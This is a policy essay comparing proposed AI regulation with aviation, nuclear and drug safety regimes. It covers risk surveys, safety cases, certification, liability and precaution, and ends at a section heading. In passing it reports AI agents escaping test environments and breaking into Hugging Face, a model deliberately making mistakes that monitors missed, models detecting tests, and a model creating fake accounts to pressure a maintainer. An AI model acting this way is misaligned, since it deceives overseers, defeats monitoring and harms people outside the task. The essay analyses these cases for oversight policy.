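### Boarding an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of crashing

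In March 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the founders of the Center for Humane Technology, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, asked readers of the New York Times to imagine boarding an aircraft when half of the engineers who built it say there is at least a 10% chance that it will crash and kill everyone on board. They argued that technology companies were racing to put all of humanity on that aircraft.

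The figure came from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group. AI Impacts contacted about 4,300 people who had published at two large machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them responded. It gave different questions to different groups, so only 162 people answered the question about extinction, though the essay implied that more than 700 researchers had. Their median answer was a 10% chance that human inability to control future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

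Another 149 people answered a broader question about AI causing extinction or loss of power in any way, and their median was 5%. Losing control is only one of those ways, so the narrower question should not have had a higher median. Either chance or the wording made a large difference. The people surveyed had published research papers, but most had not built the systems in question, so they were more like a sample of aeronautical engineers than the engineers of one aircraft.

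AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 respondents from six conferences and journals. It used three wordings to ask how likely AI was to cause an outcome as bad as extinction, and the median answers were 5%, 10% and 5%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. The larger survey supports the claim that a great many AI researchers take the danger seriously. Estimates were lower in a 2022 forecasting tournament, where the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median among forecasters with excellent records was 0.38%.

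Comparing such estimates with aviation's target requires expressing both over the same length of time. A decade has about 87,700 hours, so at 10⁻⁹ an hour, the chance of a catastrophic failure over a decade of continuous flight is about 9 in 100,000. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade is over 1,000 times higher.

That ratio makes aircraft look safer than the rules require, because 10⁻⁹ an hour is the limit for a single kind of failure. All hundred kinds together are allowed to reach 10⁻⁷ an hour, or just under 1% over a decade of continuous flight, and the estimate for AI is then only about 11 times higher. But a passenger's risk on a two-hour flight at the same rate is 2 in 10 million, and a 10% chance of crashing is 500,000 times higher than that. All of these calculations are correct, so the ratio depends mostly on which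 one a writer chooses.

The 10% looks even less extraordinary when compared with the risk from reactors. The United States has about 95 power reactors. If each only just met the benchmark, the chance of at least one core-damage event in a decade would be about 9%. Americans tolerate a limit of this kind partly because most plants should do better than the benchmark, but mainly because core damage usually falls far short of a catastrophe. Comparing probabilities alone therefore understates the case against AI. A crash kills a few hundred people, while the survey question concerned the whole of humanity, and regulators generally demand lower probabilities for accidents that would kill more people.

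The comparison faces a more serious objection than the choice of ratio. Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of AI's existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an engineer can calculate how often a part will fail from a theory of how it works. Human extinction by AI has no past cases to count, and no tested theory predicts it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check whether they are good at predicting an event that has never happened.

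Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the New York Times' Ezra Klein that Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of societal destruction was irresponsible and not grounded in science. Huang pointed out that Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had once wrongly advised people to stop training radiologists.

Engineering estimates are also imperfect. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and five had suffered severe core damage. That rate is about three times the American benchmark, although four of the five were outside the United States. But the discrepancy is known because reactors have an operating record to compare with the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that 10% for AI and 10⁻⁹ for a wing or a rudder are different kinds of number, and dividing one by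 the other gives a result that looks far more precise than it is.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that the lack of a sound figure is itself the problem. If a manufacturer told the FAA that nobody could calculate the chance of a crash, the FAA would not let the aircraft carry passengers, and it would not have to prove that the aircraft was dangerous.

This is a good reply, and it now depends on who has to prove safety or danger, no longer on the 10% figure. Aviation law puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, but most products are sold without anyone calculating how often they kill people. Aircraft makers bear the burden because a crash can kill hundreds of people who had no means of inspecting the aircraft. Treating AI the same way requires showing that its failures could be at least as bad, which is premise 3 of the argument. The surveys are some evidence for that premise, even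 if the exact percentages mean little.

### Borrowing the burden of proof

Several proposals would move this burden to AI developers. Under what supporters call affirmative safety, a developer would have to show that its activities keep risk below an agreed limit. A lack of evidence that they exceed the limit would not be enough. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend this approach, with wide margins of safety because both the risk and the effect of safeguards are uncertain. They want companies to measure how much a model adds to a danger by comparing what people could do with and without it. They would rather set "good, not perfect" thresholds than wait for better data.

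Someone still has to decide what the limit is. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold:

- A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training. It is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so it should only pick out models for closer examination.
- A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving substantial help to a weapon maker. Most company policies use thresholds of this kind.
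- A risk threshold states how likely a given harm may be. A company might decide, for instance, that a release must not raise the chance of a terrorist acquiring a biological weapon by more than 0.01%.

The third kind, the risk threshold, resembles aviation's 10⁻⁹. Koessler and colleagues argue that it would require a company to state in advance how much danger it is willing to impose on others, and would make it harder to redefine "acceptable" when a profitable model turned out to be risky. But present risk estimates are so unreliable that a company could produce a low number whenever it needed one. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They add that regulators would have the most legitimacy to set the limits.

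The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses its benchmark in much the same way. Capability thresholds are weaker than they look, though, because choosing one still requires an unreliable estimate of how much risk the capability creates. That estimate is made at an earlier stage, where fewer people will notice it.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It does not reduce everything to one number. British regulators already require safety cases from nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four arguments that an AI developer could make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe; outside controls are strong enough to prevent one; the model could cause one but is trustworthy enough not to; or, for very advanced models, trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe.

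Recent evidence makes each of these arguments harder to defend. OpenAI's Astra reached the company's Critical level for hacking, so a developer can no longer rely on the argument from inability in that field. The argument from controls depends on monitors that work, and in one test OpenAI's monitors missed most of the mistakes that Astra made on purpose. Evaluation awareness weakens the argument from trustworthiness, and therefore also the argument from AI advisers. A safety case for a narrow use with close supervision may still be possible. A safety case for unrestricted internal use would have gaps that a competent reviewer could identify, and exposing such gaps is a main purpose of writing one.

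### Statistical certification

Levy and Perl want to return to a numerical limit on risk. They complain that the world's main AI laws and frameworks call for acceptable risk without specifying how much is acceptable. They propose that a public authority set a maximum failure probability, δ, and define the range of inputs over which the system has to meet it. An independent test would then estimate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system would pass if that bound was below δ.

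The test works as follows for a system that recognises objects in pictures:

1. The tester takes a picture and makes many slightly altered copies of it.
2. The system examines each copy, and the tester records its highest level of confidence in any wrong answer.
3. The tester checks whether these confidence levels follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and transforms them mathematically if they don't.
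4. From the curve, the tester calculates how often a random alteration would push a wrong answer past the limit.
5. The tester repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

The procedure Levy and Perl demonstrate doesn't require anyone to see inside the system, which suits developers who want to protect their secrets. Its estimates came within 1% of the exact answers on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with 300 artificial neurons each. They took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. Levy and Perl also test the procedure on an automatic braking system.

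The method relies heavily on the assumption that the distribution is a bell curve. A tester who has never seen a failure estimates its probability from the shape of the curve, and the estimate will be too low if the real distribution has more extreme values. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption doesn't always hold, and cite language models reading text with random typing errors as a difficult case.

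The margin for sampling error causes trouble too. It comes from a standard formula called Hoeffding's inequality, by which the number of samples needed for a margin of m, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.84/m²

A margin of error of one percentage point requires about 18,400 samples. A margin of one in 10,000 requires 184 million, and a margin of one in a billion is not feasible.

The test measures accidental errors and leaves out deliberate attacks, so even a perfect estimate would not show what happens when a criminal tries to get hacking advice. Randomly altering a picture is also very different from having a group of agents look for a way out of a test environment. The method could be valuable for cars that brake by themselves, where engineers can describe the inputs and recognise a failure. For frontier AI, the hard part is defining the range of inputs, which an authority must do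 before it can certify anything.

Levy and Perl's criticism of existing tests is better supported. They cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests in 5 to 20% of cases after trivial changes to the wording. A model could therefore pass a safety test and then fail the same questions when they are slightly rephrased.

### Amodei's agency and Huang's advice

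Amodei's June 2026 proposal for an agency like the FAA is less demanding than aviation law on the burden of proof. An aircraft maker gets a certificate only after showing that the design meets the standards. Under Amodei's detailed plan, the government could block a model if it concluded from outside tests that the risk was unacceptable, but it isn't clear that it could do so if the tests were inconclusive. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei says that models should not be released unless they "meet high standards of safety", which would put the burden on the developer. Legislators would have to choose between the two versions, and their choice could decide most cases because the safety tests described in the previous section gave weak results.

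The plan sets no numerical target. It would let a government agency or government-licensed private organisations carry out the tests. It would also add security standards, prompt reporting of incidents, and protection against political favouritism. Amodei also expects that aircraft may soon be the wrong model. If AI systems come to resemble nuclear material that could be made into weapons, governments may need much stricter rules.

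David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, calls the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he predicts long queues of models waiting for approval and an advantage for China, which he says would not adopt the same constraints. California's DMV already regulates one use of AI, since it issues permits for self-driving cars.

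Huang's answer was "Don't ship the product." He told Klein that a company with an unsafe model can simply hold it back, and that nobody is forcing the company to release it. Vesti.bg's *Nvidia* reports that he compared AI companies to vehicle makers, saying none of them would put an untested and unpredictable robotaxi on public roads. TechSpot's *AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026) reports that he considers existing laws sufficient, since a company that releases a dangerous product already risks civil and perhaps criminal liability.

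Huang is stricter than the slogan suggests. He said that if a laboratory really could not contain its experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He also supports outside safety auditors. According to Dina, Huang said that Nvidia spends about 80% of its effort on checking designs and 20% on creating them, whereas most AI laboratories put 80% into new capabilities. He expects the laboratories to reverse those proportions.

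"Don't ship the product" is good advice for a company that knows its product is unsafe, but it doesn't help one that wrongly believes its product is safe. Drug companies believe in most of the medicines that fail their trials, and OpenAI believed that its test environment was secure. Certification exists so that the decision to ship doesn't depend on the maker's belief. The robotaxi comparison has the same weakness, because a company in California can't put a driverless car on the road on its own judgement alone.

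The advice to close an uncontrollable laboratory also leaves unclear who "we" are. A company might close its own laboratory, or a court might order it to after a disaster. Forcing it to close before a disaster would require someone with the power to inspect the laboratory and stop its work, which is most of what Amodei is asking for.

Huang also told Klein that he had never heard chief executives ask for relief from antitrust law so that they could pace themselves. This may show that their excuse is weak, but the legal risk is real. TechSpot reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI face an antitrust suit over an agreement to slow AI development. Huang has his own interests, since the laboratories are among Nvidia's largest customers and Nvidia now owns Hugging Face.

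### What the law requires now

Carmakers in the European Union need a certificate for a new type of car. The EU also has the most extensive AI law, the AI Act, but it lets companies release frontier models without the European Commission's approval. Under the Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model has to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and order a model off the market. The Act has separate rules for AI in high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, but Levy and Perl note that companies mostly certify themselves under those rules.

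California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must publish their safety policies, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This partly covers the gap that Stix and colleagues describe, although developers only have to report and don't need permission. Amodei's company supported the law and similar ones in New York and Illinois.

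No US federal law requires AI models to be approved before release. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renewed earlier agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 assessments but had no permanent legal standing.

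President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a voluntary framework that asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners get them. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, but that refusing to take part might harm a company.

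On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until 1 July. Later in June, OpenAI said it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this restriction to pressure from the administration. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

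The description is fair, since the government has delayed or restricted the release of three frontier models. But these interventions have little in common with the FAA's work. Aircraft makers can read the standards their designs have to meet. The administration finished its AI framework in August but had not published it when Conner wrote, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary and "post-hoc", and suggests that the action against Anthropic had more to do with the company's feud with the administration than with danger. Amodei had asked for safeguards against this kind of intervention.

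Industry leaders have since signed a White House accord on superintelligence, which asks companies for internal controls, outside auditors and an independent board committee. The L.A. Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* objects that the accord gives government no role in oversight. It also quotes Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that longstanding laws, including product liability, already apply to AI companies. Huang agrees with Khan on that point, but those laws mostly let people seek compensation after an injury and rarely require a company to prove anything beforehand.

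## Learning from accidents and paying for them afterwards

Approval rules apply before anyone gets hurt. Another approach is to allow a technology, learn from its accidents and make those responsible pay. People who prefer this approach for AI have their own comparison, and the best-known person to use it is Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and worked at Meta until late 2025.

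### LeCun's turbojet

In June 2023, LeCun told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. TechSpot quotes his conclusion that turbojets eventually became "incredibly reliable and safe". *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’* (Kahn, 2023) reports that LeCun made the same comparison at a Meta event in Paris that month. He credited careful engineering and safety protocols for making turbojets safe, and suggested that Hinton and Bengio lacked imagination.

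The comparison combines two claims, and a person could accept either one without the other. The first is that it is too early to worry about superhuman AI because nobody knows how it will work. The second is that gradual refinement will make it safe once engineers start building it.

Both claims are older than the BBC interview. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes a half-joking Facebook post in which LeCun put any risk at least a few decades away and wrote that a robot takeover would require many stupid mistakes at once, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that you can't turn off. LeCun meant this as a car nobody would build, but ten years later Jack Clark of Anthropic used a very similar car to describe his own industry.

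LeCun discussed aircraft safety in an interview on 19 May 2023, published in JoongAng Ilbo as *AI에 인류멸종? 1초도 믿은 적 없다"…'딥러닝 아버지' 반기*. He said that aircraft became safe through decades of trial and correction, and that AI needs the same process. He accepted regulation of consumer products but opposed regulating research.

### Whether it is too early

The 1930 date in the comparison is less reassuring than it seems. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, and the first jet aircraft flew in August 1939. Someone who started work on turbojet safety in 1930 would have had nine years before that flight, which is not long for a hard engineering problem.

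LeCun has also shortened his own forecasts. In 2023 he thought machines more intelligent than people were many years, perhaps decades, away. In July 2025 he told Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic that AI might match people in nearly every field within a decade, though he expected it to take longer (transcript in Digital Watch, *Steering the future of AI*, 2025).

LeCun is calm mainly because he thinks that language models, the basis of today's frontier AI, cannot lead to human-level intelligence. At the Paris event he agreed with critics that these models were unsafe, but said they were "not the future" and predicted that developers would almost completely abandon them within a few years. Companies have instead kept building them.

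Yann LeCun has not changed his view of language models. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he says current AI doesn't come close to animals in understanding the physical world or in planning. In June, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), he called better language models a slow way to human-level AI. His company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build an alternative. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that on 16 September he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that language models were very limited.

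Dangerous AI has turned out not to need human-level intelligence, though LeCun may be right that human-level AI needs a different design. In 2023 he pointed out that AI couldn't clear a table and load a dishwasher, as a ten-year-old can, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't need those skills. A year before the break-in, he told Thompson that language models were gaining power, "but not by huge amounts", and that little harm had come of them. The claim that it is too early may still hold for machines that outthink people at everything, but it no longer holds for AI that can do serious damage.

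In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said the recent incidents did not worry him either. He called them "totally preventable" and said the agents had done what people asked of them, in test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". He is probably right about the test environments. But in 2023 he was confident because he believed people were not stupid enough to give great power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in test environments. Most accidents are preventable and happen because nobody prevents them, so calling these incidents preventable is not much reassurance.

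### What refinement cost

LeCun said in TIME's *Yann LeCun* that airliners took decades of fine-tuning to become extremely safe. The magazine added in an editor's note that thousands of passengers had died in the process.

The first turbojet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, entered service in May 1952. A year later one broke up in a storm near Calcutta, killing 43 people, and investigators blamed the weather. In January 1954 another fell into the sea off Elba, killing 35. The airline stopped flying its Comets while engineers made about 60 modifications to address every cause they could think of. Flights resumed in March, and 16 days later a third Comet crashed near Naples, killing 21. The British government then withdrew the aircraft's certificate.

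The turbojets had worked well. The Royal Navy raised much of the Comet that had crashed off Elba, and government scientists at Farnborough put another Comet's cabin in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights the cabin burst, because the changes in pressure had cracked the metal. De Havilland's tests had suggested that the cabin would last several times longer, but the company had first put its test section under unusually high pressure, which accidentally made the metal more resistant to cracking. A public inquiry published the findings, so rival manufacturers could use them too. A redesigned Comet carried passengers across the Atlantic in 1958.

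Medicines improved in a similar way, though much of the change was to the law. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved the drug sulfanilamide in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. The company checked the product's flavour and appearance but not its safety, because no law required safety testing. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the product only because the label called it an elixir, which implied that it contained alcohol when it had none. In June 1938 Congress passed a law that required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

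That law protected Americans from thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company, Grünenthal, began to sell in 1957. By the time the company withdrew it in November 1961, thalidomide had caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies worldwide. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the application without better evidence. The agency counted 17 affected births, mostly from samples that doctors had handed out. West Germany had no comparable law, although its legislators could have learned from what happened in 1937.

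The history of car safety gives LeCun more support. Between 1921 and 1966, American road deaths fell from about 24 to 5.5 per 100 million miles travelled, with no federal safety standards for new cars. But people drove far more, so about 50,000 died in 1966, and the total killed since the first cars had passed 1.5 million. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that year. The rate is now below 1.5, though better roads, emergency medicine and drink-driving laws account for some of the fall.

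LeCun himself is proud of automatic emergency braking, which uses a kind of neural network he pioneered. In his conversation with Manyika, he says it has cut frontal collisions by 40% in Europe. Engineers refined the system, and the law there requires it in every new car.

History therefore supports LeCun on an important point. Nobody in 1930 could have written the rules that make airliners safe, because many of those rules came from wrecks. But history does not support the idea that engineers made airliners safe without public authorities or without heavy losses.

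Thompson raised much the same objection in 2025. LeCun had compared the chance of AI harming people with the chance of your next jetliner blowing up, and Thompson replied that aviation is one of the most regulated industries in the world. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also needs testing and official permission, but that chatbots don't because the risk of major harm is small. So he accepts approval before use for products that are dangerous enough, and disagrees with Amodei largely about whether frontier models are among them.

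### What made it possible to learn

People learned from the Comet because several conditions held at once, and only some of them hold for frontier AI.

| Condition | The Comet | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Society survives the failure | 99 people died in three crashes | True of every incident so far |
| Evidence survives | The navy raised the wreck | Companies keep detailed logs, but models' written reasoning is getting harder to read |
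| Investigators are independent | Government scientists and a public inquiry | Mostly the company itself, or outsiders with its permission |
| Others see the findings | The inquiry published them | Companies publish some and withhold others |
| Someone can ground the fleet | The government withdrew the certificate | Possible for models that a company runs, impossible for published copies |

One advantage AI has over aviation is that researchers can rerun an incident, which they can't do with a plane crash. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, replayed its own July incident with newer models. The replay resembles the water tank tests at Farnborough, except that some AI models can detect when they are being tested.

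The lack of independent investigators is a bigger weakness. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes. It neither makes the aviation rules nor sells aircraft, so it can blame the regulator as well as the manufacturer. Frontier AI has no equivalent, and OpenAI itself wrote the main technical account of how its agents escaped.

Governments have some power to take a model out of service, as the US Commerce Department showed in June. But no authority can recall a model once people have downloaded copies, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. LeCun argues that open models are safer because more people can examine them and fix their faults. That may well be true of ordinary faults. But releasing a corrected version doesn't remove copies of the old one, which matters when a fault is as serious as one that would ground an airliner.

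### Reporting near misses

The aviation industry also learns from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

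The government responded with a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and controllers describe their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalise people for honest mistakes they report promptly. California's and the EU's rules for reporting serious AI incidents are less inviting, since they require a company to report itself to an authority that can help punish it.

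Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants to put this kind of learning at the centre of AI law. Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, argues that regulators can't foresee every task, tool and setting in which people will use a general-purpose model. A certificate issued today says nothing about a tool that someone invents next year. Stoica proposes an "AI Safety Management System", under which:

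- independent assessors would keep checking how models behave in use;
- obligations would grow with a system's impact and autonomy;
- companies that monitored their systems in good faith, disclosed incidents and fixed them quickly would get some legal protection.

The term "safety management system" comes from aviation, where it means a routine for finding hazards, reducing them and checking whether the remedy worked. American airlines must have one, but they must also fly certified aircraft, so the precedent supports continuous checking in addition to approval. Stoica's text partly accepts this, since it keeps tests before release as a "baseline". The comparison with people also gives some support to approval beforehand, because surgeons need a licence before they operate, even though nobody goes to prison for being able to commit a crime.

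The proposal's main weakness is its focus on deployed systems. Assessors who watched only models in public use would have missed the early stages of the Hugging Face break-in. Stoica also has a stake in the matter because he co-founded several AI companies, including Arena, which ranks models by user ratings.

### Prison and damages

The other remedy after an accident is to punish the people responsible or make them pay. The economist Dean Baker argues in Common Dreams that criminal liability is the simplest way to control AI companies. Baker would welcome sensible regulation but doubts that the officials now running American government departments would provide it. State prosecutors and private plaintiffs could bring cases without those officials.

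Baker sets extinction aside and considers more ordinary disasters that AI might cause, such as disrupting a city's traffic signals, falsifying a drug trial or scrambling a bank's records. Each is very unlikely, but there may be millions of such possibilities, so Baker expects one to happen before long. If executives knew they could lose their fortunes and go to prison, they would take more care, just as the threat of jail deters drunk drivers.

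Drunk driving is a better precedent for precaution than Baker intends. Police can act before a crash because driving with a blood alcohol level above the legal limit is itself an offence, and the law lets them test for it. An AI equivalent would need a legal definition of reckless development and someone with the power to inspect laboratories. That would amount to a regulator, which Baker hoped to do without.

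Prosecutions had disappointing results in the cases above. Massengill paid a fine of about $26,000 for mislabelling. West German prosecutors put Grünenthal staff on trial in 1968, but the court ended the case without a verdict in 1970, after the company agreed to pay the victims 100 million marks.

The threat of prison can also make it harder to learn from accidents. An executive who may face charges has good reason to write less down, and a public warning about a product could become evidence that its maker knew the danger. Aviation protects people who report honest mistakes and leaves crimes to the courts. AI law could make the same distinction, but it would have to do so before an accident, since people are unlikely to confess in the hope of a later amnesty.

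Civil liability is less dramatic and easier to use. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes an American case from 1932 in which a tugboat lost its cargo because it had no working radio. Most tugs had none, but the court still found negligence, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, AI companies couldn't excuse themselves by showing that their rivals were equally careless. Voluntary safety standards could help a court decide what counts as reasonable care. The European Union was preparing a special law on AI liability but abandoned it in early 2025.

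Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $10 billion. Other people bear the remaining $90 billion, and the company has no financial reason to spend more than $10 billion to remove the risk.

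*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends applying the nuclear industry's liability rules to AI events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The developer alone would be liable, whether or not it was at fault, up to a limit set by law, and would have to buy insurance up to that limit. Trout thinks the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk, and insurance premiums would make them pay for that risk in advance.

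Insurers might also act as inspectors. Nuclear accidents are too rare for insurers to rely on ordinary statistics, so American insurers send engineers to examine the plants. The industry's own safety institute also has considerable power. When its warnings about one utility were ignored, it took them to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and two top executives lost their jobs. Trout regards this as proof that private oversight can work. But the warnings were effective partly because the commission could shut the plant, so the episode is weak evidence for insurance without a regulator. Trout accepts that insurance can't fully replace regulation.

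The cap is the difficult part. American law provides about $16 billion for the victims of a nuclear accident. In 2023 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about 23 trillion yen (some $160 billion), including roughly a third for dismantling the plant. Trout doubted in 2024 that a cap far above $200 billion would make AI developers more careful, but also wanted the cap to be well above what they could pay. Investors have since valued Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, so a cap of $200 billion might now protect its shareholders from damages the company could pay, although its value would probably collapse after a catastrophe.

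### Harm that nobody can learn from or pay for

A second article in Common Dreams, published before Anthropic went public in November, argues that no fund could compensate for an existential catastrophe. Victims of a chemical plant explosion can turn to insurance, bonds or compensation funds, but these all assume that money can make up for the harm afterwards. The article therefore calls on Congress to require a licence and independent tests, and to create a power to halt an activity before it causes harm.

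This is premise 3 of the argument for precautionary regulation, that the harm could be irrecoverable. Trial and error works only if people can try again after a failure. Britain could lose three Comets and build a better one, but if AI killed or permanently disempowered everyone, nobody could investigate, sue or be sued. The threat of damages would give executives no reason for caution beyond their own wish to stay alive.

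The limit doesn't apply to most AI accidents. Society could recover from Baker's scrambled bank and disrupted traffic signals, though not everyone hurt would, and reporting and liability may work better than a licence for such cases. Society could also recover from LeCun's favourite examples. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he dismissed security fears in June 2026 by saying that email had brought spam and scams, and that people had fixed those. Spam filters improved because they could fail millions of times a day while doing almost no harm. But he overstated the success, since criminals still steal billions of dollars a year through email fraud.

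### Whether the warnings of 2026 have worked

Disasters often follow smaller warnings, so defenders of refinement can reply that society never has to wait for a fatal accident to learn. But the warnings don't always help. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut off the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and nobody was hurt. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to alert other plants, but no clear warning reached their operators. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

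By that standard, the Hugging Face incident has been a fairly good warning inside OpenAI, which extended its monitoring, paused some training and delayed its Astra model. It has been less effective elsewhere. Six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary commitment at the White House on 29 September. Common Dreams reports that President Trump rejected cooperation with China on AI that month and agreed only to a channel for discussing incidents. Congress has passed no law in response, but it is too soon to call that a failure, since the 1938 drug law took about eight months.

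The people who could learn from a near miss may never hear about it. Baker recounts that the US Navy sent helicopters to board a Chinese cargo ship because of a mistaken AI report that it was carrying parts for Iran's nuclear programme. Someone checked the information in time and called the helicopters back. A law on incidents at AI companies would not necessarily cover a mistake made by a military customer.

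People can also draw the wrong lesson from a warning, as they did when they made 60 modifications to the Comet. If LeCun is right that insecure test environments caused this year's incidents, more secure ones will largely solve the problem. But in the UK institute's July test, Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. A sealed environment would have prevented this, but it would not have revealed why the model did it, and the same tendency could reappear wherever a model needs internet access to be useful.

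Some dangers give more warning than others. A break-in at one company is a small version of a break-in at a thousand, so it gives useful warning of the larger attack. It gives much less warning of someone using a stolen model to help make a pandemic virus, because the first success could be the catastrophe. Governments could not count on a smaller accident coming before a disaster of that kind, so they would have to act on test results and forecasts.

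## Does poor visibility justify precaution?

A government that acts on test results and forecasts restricts people before anyone can show that they have caused harm. According to Premise 5, this is right when the other four premises are true. Drivers in fog don't need this premise to justify slowing down, because they can do so without anyone's permission or orders. Moving from "we cannot see" to "the state should restrict" requires a claim about public power, which its defenders usually base on the precautionary principle.

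### Two versions of the principle

The precautionary principle grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s. Its best-known text is Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage.

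In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares it with the Rio text. The Wingspread statement calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Unlike the Rio text, it does not require the threat to be serious or irreversible.

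The headlights argument needs a stronger principle than the Rio version, which only rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay. A government could satisfy the Rio version by funding Bengio's research programme without restricting AI companies. The Rio version also doesn't defeat Anthropic's old argument that a law written too early would miss the important risks. Principle 15 covers only cost-effective measures, and a law that missed those risks might not be cost-effective.

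To conclude that governments should set limits now, the argument needs either a rule for when a threat justifies restriction or a burden of proof like Wingspread's. According to the encyclopedia, defenders of such a burden usually mean that a company must meet some set standard of evidence. Critics often take it to mean that the company must prove its product safe beyond all doubt, which would stop nearly everything. Defenders add that the burden gives companies a reason to look for dangers, whereas a company that can operate until somebody proves harm may prefer not to know about them.

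Regulators and companies can also share the burden of proof. The regulator offers some evidence that serious harm is possible, and the company then has to supply information to get approval. This arrangement suits frontier AI because the companies hold most of the relevant information.

### Gardiner's four conditions

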